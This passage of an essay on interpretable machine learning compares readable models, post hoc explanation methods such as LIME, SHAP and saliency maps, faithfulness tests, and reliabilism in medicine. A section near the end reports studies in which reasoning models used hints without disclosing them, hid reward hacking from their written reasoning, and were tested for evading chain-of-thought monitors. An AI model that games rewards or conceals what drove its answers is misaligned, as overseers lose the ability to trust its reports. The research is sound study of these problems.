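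Because the curves only add up, some simple rules are beyond such a model. The small loan network described earlier flags applications when the form and the credit bureau disagree. Suppose an additive model correctly gives 0 when neither source reports a loan and 1 when only one does. Its answer when both do is then fixed:

*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) = [*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0)] + [*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1)] − [*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0)] = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2

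The right answer is 0. (The constant *b* is left out here, and including it changes nothing.) The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, addresses this by adding terms for selected pairs of inputs, which an analyst can print as contour maps. Patterns that depend on many inputs at once are still a problem, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such patterns dominate.

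### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a set of readable rules learned from the same records contained the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned the same pattern and could not check what else the networks had learned, so they decided against using them on patients. When Caruana's team later fitted an additive model to the data, its term for asthma showed the pattern, and there were similar patterns for heart disease and chest pain.

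Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked very well. The models had learned how patients fare with the care they normally get, but the hospitals wanted to know who would be safe without that care.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% is accurate for both the patients it was trained on and those held back for testing, because the same hospitals treated both groups in the same way. Raising the estimate to 25% would make the test result worse. The mistake would show up only when hospitals started sending patients with asthma home.

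Doctors who can see the asthma term can change it. Deleting asthma from the records may not help, since other inputs can carry the same information. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found this problem in an EBM that identified people who had had a heart attack from their answers to a US health survey. With the same cut-off for everyone, the model detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks and 75.4% of the women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points across repeated runs. Removing every term that involved sex only reduced it to 4.3, because other answers acted as proxies for sex. Also adjusting the baseline for each group reduced it to 1.0.

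Setting separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap to 1.3 points, but this repair worked about as well on an opaque model. The EBM added a list of the terms through which sex affected the score, including combinations of sex with age, general health and smoking.

A reader also has to be able to recognise a mistake. Any doctor would question whether asthma protects people from pneumonia, but few borrowers would know whether a mortgage should earn them 55 points from SCHUFA.

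### Does readability cost accuracy?

*Transparent AI* compares a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and explains nothing with a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. It predicts that most people would hesitate to use the tool. But if the gap were that large, choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per thousand patients, which is a lot to accept in exchange for explanations.

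Rudin denies that readable models are usually less accurate than opaque ones, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this group (the "Rashomon set"), the more likely it is to include a readable one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists for a given dataset or that an algorithm will find it.

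She adds that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let her team correct errors in the data and process the data better, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark of readable models, covering 216 datasets. EBMs did best. At predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, had a clear lead. On yes-or-no questions, which include credit and bail decisions, the EBM's advantage was slight and most of the other methods performed similarly. A lender that prefers a small tree to an EBM may therefore lose little accuracy. But the benchmark included no opaque models,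 so it doesn't show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones, or by how much.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model, on a total of 430 datasets. Neither kind consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but that advantage shrank over time. These results support Rudin less than they seem to, because most of the networks were small and of an old design, and the review classed any network with 150 weights or more as large. Results also varied much more between papers than within them, which suggests that much depended on how carefully the researchers set up each model. The search for papers ended in November 2024, and the competing models have changed since then.

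The new competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. They fill in the missing column of a new table without further training. *TabArena* (2025), which introduced a regularly updated benchmark, ranked two early examples below ordinary networks and boosted trees. By October 2026, foundation models held the top ten places among 99 methods on 51 datasets, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on the eleventh-ranked model.

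The leaderboard gives each method's average gap to the best result on each dataset. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the gap as

gap = (method's error − best error) / method's error × 100%

| Method | Kind | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (tuned) | many trees added together | 18.1% |
| EBM (tuned) | readable additive model | 21.2% |
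| Random forest (tuned) | many trees averaged | 23.4% |
| Linear model (tuned) | one weight per input | 34.6% |

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who defaulted than to a random person who didn't. If the best method ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, its error is 10%, and a method with a gap of 21.2% has an error of 12.7%, a difference that would matter to a bank with a million customers.

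EBMs are still close to XGBoost and ahead of random forests, so Rudin was largely right about the black boxes of 2018. But EBMs are well behind the best black boxes of 2026, and linear models, the closest thing on the list to a scorecard, are even further behind.

But an average over 51 datasets is a poor guide to any one of them. In the heart attack survey, which had 442,067 respondents, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models and found almost no difference. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, a foundation model called TabICL 0.8440 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The choice of which survey questions to use mattered far more. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their inputs included a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which often follow from a heart problem doctors already know about. Leaving out those two answers lowered every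 model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst. The study did not test the foundation models that led the table in October 2026, so it may understate how well an opaque model could do.

The loss of accuracy from using a readable model thus ranges from almost nothing to substantial, and an organisation has to measure it on its own data. Rudin proposed two policies. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The second, milder rule fits the evidence better because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how well readable models perform. It would also push organisations to try a readable model, which Rudin says many researchers never do. Sellers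 have little reason to try, because nobody can charge a licence fee for a model made of three short rules.

Some researchers look for a compromise between readable and opaque models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was on a par with that of existing foundation models. A clerk deciding on loans could see which earlier borrowers counted towards a refusal and how much, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant, which is where a hidden bias would be.

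### Readable models that grow

A common objection, which Lipton's examples illustrated, is that models stop being readable as they grow. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to six questions in a row because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of parts. Even six questions allow 64 endpoints. Additive models also become harder to read as they gain pairwise terms. With 37 inputs there are 666 possible pairs, and even a few dozen contour maps are a lot to check. According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the maps that EBMs and similar models produce are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know about the subject. If so, some of the EBM's accuracy in the table comes from parts that nobody can really read.

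Rudin replies that much of this size is unnecessary. Older methods build a tree one question at a time without revising earlier ones, so they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. An algorithm that penalizes every condition, as RiskSLIM does, can find the shorter version. Billa and colleagues' results support her. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced trees that were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, though they took around a hundred times longer to train. Koike addresses the problem by forcing every pairwise term into one simple hill-like shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models matched standard additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairwise terms.

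These results answer the objection only where a short model is nearly as accurate as a long one. Where the extra terms improve predictions, the organisation has to choose between accuracy and a model its staff can check.

### Images, speech and language

All these models need inputs that are each meaningful on their own. Age and prior arrests are, but the brightness of a single pixel is not, because the same dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. Likewise, a sound recording contains thousands of numbers per second, and none of them alone is evidence for a word.

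Words are recognisable parts of a text, but their meaning depends on the words around them. In a loan application, "never" should count for the applicant in "never missed a payment" and against her in "never paid on time". An additive model with one term per word has to give "never" the same weight in both phrases. Adding a term for each pair of words would solve this case, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs.

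For images, Rudin and her colleagues designed a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of photographs it was trained on. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known examples. A weighted sum of the similarities determines the answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, so a birdwatcher who disagrees about the throat can't find out whether the network compared its colour, texture or lighting.

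General-purpose language models are a harder case, because they have no fixed list of inputs and their output is text instead of a score. No scorecard or tree can summarise a contract or answer an open question, so there is no readable model to compare them with on accuracy. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin's position would be to keep such a model away from the decision itself. A bank could use one to copy an applicant's income from a scanned payslip and then apply a scorecard to the figure. Nobody could follow how the model read the payslip, but a clerk could check the figure against it.

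## The case for explaining a decision after it is made

Some organisations will use an opaque model because no readable one can do the job or because the readable ones make more mistakes. The people affected by its decisions still need reasons. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex one needs a simpler approximation that people can understand. Rudin objected that such an approximation must be wrong somewhere. Defenders of post hoc explanation accept that it leaves things out but argue that a partial account can still be useful for a particular purpose.

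Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things a refused applicant may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different result next time. Suppose a bank tells her that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have accepted her on £45,000. She now knows what counted against her, can object if the bank recorded her income wrongly, and knows what income to aim for. None of this requires her to know how the model works. Networks at the time had more than ten million weights, and people can keep about seven things in mind at once, so a full account of the model might be useless to her even if the bank could give one. The bank also has less reason to withhold the shorter explanation, because it reveals little about the model.

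Lipton compares a bare prediction to an adviser who tells a PhD student where to submit a paper and says nothing else. The student can't combine that answer with what she knows. The adviser could help her by pointing to similar cases, even if this revealed nothing about how the adviser thinks. Lipton also warns that insisting on models that doctors can follow might win their trust now but hinder better health care later.

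A partial explanation can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence, even if nobody has worked out how it combines that evidence. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained an opaque classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages collected separately, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

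In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) observe that data scientists often don't know how the available methods differ and default to whatever is standard in their industry. The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to check by hand.

### Four methods on one small model

Suppose a lender calculates a risk score from two facts. *A* is 1 if the applicant took out a new loan this year, and *B* is 1 if several other lenders have enquired about her. Each is 0 otherwise.

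*f* = 10*A* + 20*B* + 30*AB*

The last term adds 30 points when an applicant has both a new loan and several enquiries. She then scores 60, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. With only the loan she would score 10, and with only the enquiries 20, so the lender would accept her in either case.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, approximates an opaque model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case:

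1. Describe the case as a set of parts that people recognise, such as words, patches of a photograph or facts on a form.
2. Make many copies of it with some parts switched off at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Let each copy count in proportion to exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model to the results, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

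Our applicant has only four possible copies, counting the original. If all four count equally, the coefficients are 25 for the loan and 35 for the enquiries. If each switched-off fact makes a copy count a quarter as much, they are 34 and 44. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 40 and 50. So the explanation depends on *σ*, which somebody has to choose. With more facts, LIME can try only a sample of the copies, which makes the result partly random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook.

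The choice of parts matters too. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching off patches can't reveal why, because the tint is everywhere.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, borrows a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. The share of fact *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

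The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, *n* is the total number of facts, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the facts in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. This amounts to adding the facts one at a time, in every order, and averaging what each contributes.

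The two facts, the loan and the enquiries, can be added in either order. The loan raises the score from 0 to 10 if it is added first and from 20 to 60 if it is added second. Its share is the average of those two increases, 10 and 40, which is 25. The enquiries add 20 if they come first and 50 if they come second, so their share is 35. The two shares add up to the score of 60.

But if the applicant had no new loan, her score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20, and the lender would accept her. If she subtracted the loan's 25-point share instead, she would expect a score of 35 and another refusal. A share therefore doesn't tell her what a change would do. The formula splits the 30 points for the combination equally between the two facts, although removing either one removes all 30. No other way of dividing the 60 points would make both shares match the drops, since the drops are 40 and 50, which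 add up to 90.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's formula is the only one of its kind with three properties. The shares add up to the output, a missing fact gets nothing, and a fact's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof is a good reason to use SHAP for dividing up a total, but it doesn't show that a divided total is what the applicant needs.

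Most models can't run with a missing value, so SHAP fills it in with values from other people's records and averages the results. The shares then depend on who those people are. The calculation above compared the applicant with someone who has neither a new loan nor enquiries. Compared with people who have the enquiries but no new loan, her loan gets 40 points and her enquiries get none. Both results are correct, so a refusal letter is ambiguous unless it states the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many known failures of attribution to unstated choices like this one. Filling in values can also create impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

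Saliency maps are the usual method for photographs. The simplest kind calculates the gradient, or how fast the score for, say, "dog" changes with each pixel, and brightens the pixels with the largest values. A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a credit score rises with income up to €50,000 and then stays level, its gradient at €80,000 is zero, even though the income helped. Integrated gradients, a popular alternative, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline (often a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Other methods average the maps of several noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), mark whole regions based on a late layer of the network (GradCAM), or discard negative values while working backwards through the network (guided backpropagation).

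All these methods can be compared on the applicant if *A* and *B* may take values between 0 and 1:

| Method | New loan | Enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with someone who has neither | 25 | 35 |
| Integrated gradients, same comparison | 25 | 35 |
| LIME, a quarter as much for each fact switched off | 34 | 44 |
| Gradient | 40 | 50 |
| Actual drop in the score without that fact | 40 | 50 |

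The gradient is exactly right here only because the score rises in a straight line with each fact when the other stays fixed. If the score followed a curve instead, the gradient could be far off.

A counterfactual explanation skips the shares and describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for an altered input *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

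*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target *y′*, and the second penalises distance from the real input *x*. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, it divides the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies, then adds up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few facts. When Wachter and colleagues used squared differences in the raw numbers instead, some answers required students to have impossible grade averages of −1.6 or 8.4.

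Those students came from a dataset on US law schools. A network with 941 weights predicted their first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had scored 28 in the exam, and the network predicted a below-average result. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This showed that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

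Our applicant has two counterfactuals, one without the loan and one without the enquiries. Both are true, and a lender that sends only one can choose the one less embarrassing to itself. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. However, they treat facts as independent of each other, so an applicant may find it hard to act on a counterfactual. For instance, someone who changes jobs to earn more would have less time with her current employer, which might lower her score.

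### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

A saliency map can convincingly highlight a bird in an image even if the map has nothing to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decision ought to change.

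Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network was randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of it was random. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost any resemblance to the original almost at once. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so the shapes in the photograph show through whatever the network does. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

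In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they were no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. If a network were retrained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations would not depend on how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

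*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it also shows that a method's result on one kind of picture is poor evidence of its result on another.

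Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and found that randomising the weights changed the maps substantially. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, though, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Measuring faithfulness

A more direct test is to change the input and compare what happens with what the explanation predicts. One measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. For our applicant, SHAP's shares predict drops of 25 without the loan, 35 without the enquiries and 60 without both. The real drops are 40, 50 and 60, so the squared errors are 225, 225 and 0, an average of 150. The gradient predicts 40, 50 and 90, with an average squared error of 300, so SHAP is more faithful by this test. But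 if the test removes only one fact at a time, the gradient's average squared error is 0 and SHAP's is 225.

Two other common measures apply to explanations that pick out a few facts. Sufficiency is how well the chosen facts alone reproduce the output, and comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when they are removed. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses both for legal texts, where an unfaithful explanation can make a biased decision look principled.

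These measures can also contradict each other. Suppose an old default adds 50 points to a risk score if it appears in the bank's records, the credit bureau's or both, and a recent enquiry adds 20. An applicant with the default in both records and a recent enquiry scores 70. The model returns 50 given only the bank's record of the default, and 20 given only the enquiry. The default is the better explanation by sufficiency, because its score is closer to 70. But deleting the default from the bank's records changes nothing, because the bureau has it too, while deleting the enquiry lowers the score by 20. This makes the enquiry the better explanation by comprehensiveness, although most people would say the default was the main reason.

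In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness alone does not determine which comparisons count, and that whoever runs the test has to justify that choice by the explanation's purpose. The purpose of a refusal letter rules out some comparisons but still leaves more than one to choose from. When they examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in such letters, they found support for some of its choices but not yet for others.

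Even with a fixed measure, an explanation method's scores vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations on a scale where random ones get about 0 and perfect ones would get 1. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on a dataset of Californian house prices, but they averaged 0.29 and 0.31 on a dataset of wine ratings. So a lender can't rely on a method's good results elsewhere and has to test the method on its own model.

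### What the theorems rule out

SHAP and integrated gradients are both *complete*, meaning that the shares they give the facts add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each fact, each fact gets the same share as if its contribution were the whole model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with these properties can fail to do better than guessing at how a model responds to changes in the facts.

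Suppose a credit score depends only on income. Completeness then means that income's share equals the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 60 and the average is 50, the share is +10, whether the score rises or falls with income at her income level. She therefore can't tell from the share whether earning more would help. If she scored exactly 50, the share would be zero, however steeply the score changed with income.

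Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, they can construct one model of each kind with identical shares. Suppose a rule uses the shares to judge whether more income helps or hurts the applicant. In the worst case, its success rate on models where income helps and its success rate on models where income hurts add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

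The proof assumes a model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks generally are. But it doesn't show how often training produces such a model. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They varied one input at a time to see how the network responded, and checked whether the shares would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. The networks were small. The image tests used single pixels, which rarely mean anything by themselves, so the tabular results matter more to a lender.

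Some people do read shares this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They suggest changing the input and running the model again instead. If the output can't change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model depends on any of ten pixels, and would catch over 90% of real dependencies with no false alarms. The bank needs only one run to find out whether one applicant would have got the loan without her recent enquiries.

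Correlated facts cause a separate difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and that crediting the group as a whole can avoid this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated facts can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it always places one of any two facts above the other, all at once. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. One training run produces a model that mostly uses income, and another run on the same data produces an equally good model that mostly uses the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it can't be stable.

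Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the models conflict. This is sensible for a bank that wants to know which facts predict default. But a refused customer wants to know why one particular model refused her. SHAP calculates its values for that model correctly, and averaging them with those of 24 other models could hide the reason. The instability still matters to her, because the bank could retrain the model next month, refuse her again and give a different main reason, even though nothing about her has changed.

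### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy made a loan refusal more or less likely.

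Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven facts about each defendant, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

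Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the small credit model, both figures for the loan are correct: 25 is its share of the total, and 40 is the effect of removing it. But people choose between methods without asking which question they want answered. In a second study, with 25 researchers and practitioners, 86% of the responses about how to resolve disagreements were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing. A lender could exploit the disagreement by running several methods and sending the customer whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. Choosing the method before seeing any results would prevent that.

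### Models that explain themselves in words

Most of these methods produce a fixed list or picture. Hoffman reviewed 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found that most gave shallow explanations and did not let people interact with them, according to Afroogh and colleagues. A language model can answer follow-up questions in plain words. Reasoning models also seem to show how they reach an answer, because they write out a long chain of thought first. If that text were faithful, it would be by far the most convenient kind of explanation.

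Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness score is 25%. The researchers don't need to understand the network to run this test, because they know what they changed.

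Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They ordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. Models then chose A more often and justified that choice with arguments about the question, almost never mentioning the pattern.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used this hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain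 the omissions. Further training on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

The same team also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

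Later work found that stated reasoning is more informative when the task is harder. A hint that gives away the answer takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that models could exploit only by working through several steps. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the reasoning then almost always showed the hint in use. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

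A model's stated reasoning may not help a customer who suspects discrimination. The model can react to a foreign surname without any calculation, so it can easily leave that influence out of its reasoning. Changing the surname and running the model again is therefore a better test than reading the reasoning.

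## The case for testing instead of understanding

Testing a model with a changed surname requires no knowledge of its internals. Some philosophers think tests can justify most uses of AI in a similar way. They argue that people may rely on a system if there is good evidence that it is reliable for the task, even if nobody can say how it works.

### The argument from medicine

Much of this debate concerns medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Papers in favour of requiring explainability repeatedly cited Floridi, who wanted to make it a new principle of medical ethics alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm, while those against repeatedly cited the philosopher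 Alex John London, who argued that accuracy matters more.

London argued in 2019 that medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. But some treatments with convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

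London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it will miss more diseases. But London also wants hospitals to use a model only for decisions it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. On this view, it would have been a mistake to use the pneumonia model for an untested decision, even though nothing was wrong with its low risk estimate for patients with asthma.

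The analogy sets a high standard for AI. Lithium's trials measured what happened to patients who took it, whereas a test on stored scans measures only whether a model's output matches a known diagnosis, which makes it more like a laboratory test of a drug. Doctors may ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one, so an accurate model may not make patients any healthier. London therefore calls for trials that compare the model with standard care and measure patients' health.

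### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this idea to medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". In the paper's example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even if they can't follow the calculation.

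A good record doesn't prove that a program is reliable. Suppose two programs have each recommended ten correct doses, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. Then

P(next dose correct | reliable) > P(next dose correct | lucky so far)

The records are identical, so the hospital needs other evidence to tell which program it has. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
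- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only an arbitrary simplification in it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: the methods used to build the program have worked elsewhere.
- Expert knowledge: specialists assess the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem of trust from the diagnosis to the explanation. Suppose one program diagnoses melanoma and a second produces a heat map of the parts of the mole that led to the diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and if that means understanding the second program, she is no better off. This is a fair criticism of many post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma also overlook that reliabilism itself allows the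 doctor to trust an explanation method if it does well in tests.

Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether computational reliabilism requires transparency, meaning insight into the algorithm's workings. They first say it does not, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were among their commentators' most common worries.

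Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the indicators of reliability into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists public debate, expert debate and stress tests as examples of this scrutiny, which keeps claims of reliability open to challenge and correction.

The second group matters because a system can be very accurate and still give no good reason to believe its output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network had an AUC of 0.954, so given one photograph of each kind, it could pick out the "criminal" about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random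 and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests the original network had found a real pattern.

Durán denies that the network justifies calling anyone a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about crime. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing, but the pattern might still have come from differences between the two sets of photographs, and more photographs from the same sources would not rule that out.

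Computational reliabilism therefore requires much more than a high score. But to judge whether a pattern makes scientific sense, people need some idea of what the pattern is. That was easy here because the network was given only faces, but it would be much harder with a credit model that has hundreds of inputs.

### Interpretability as a means to other ends

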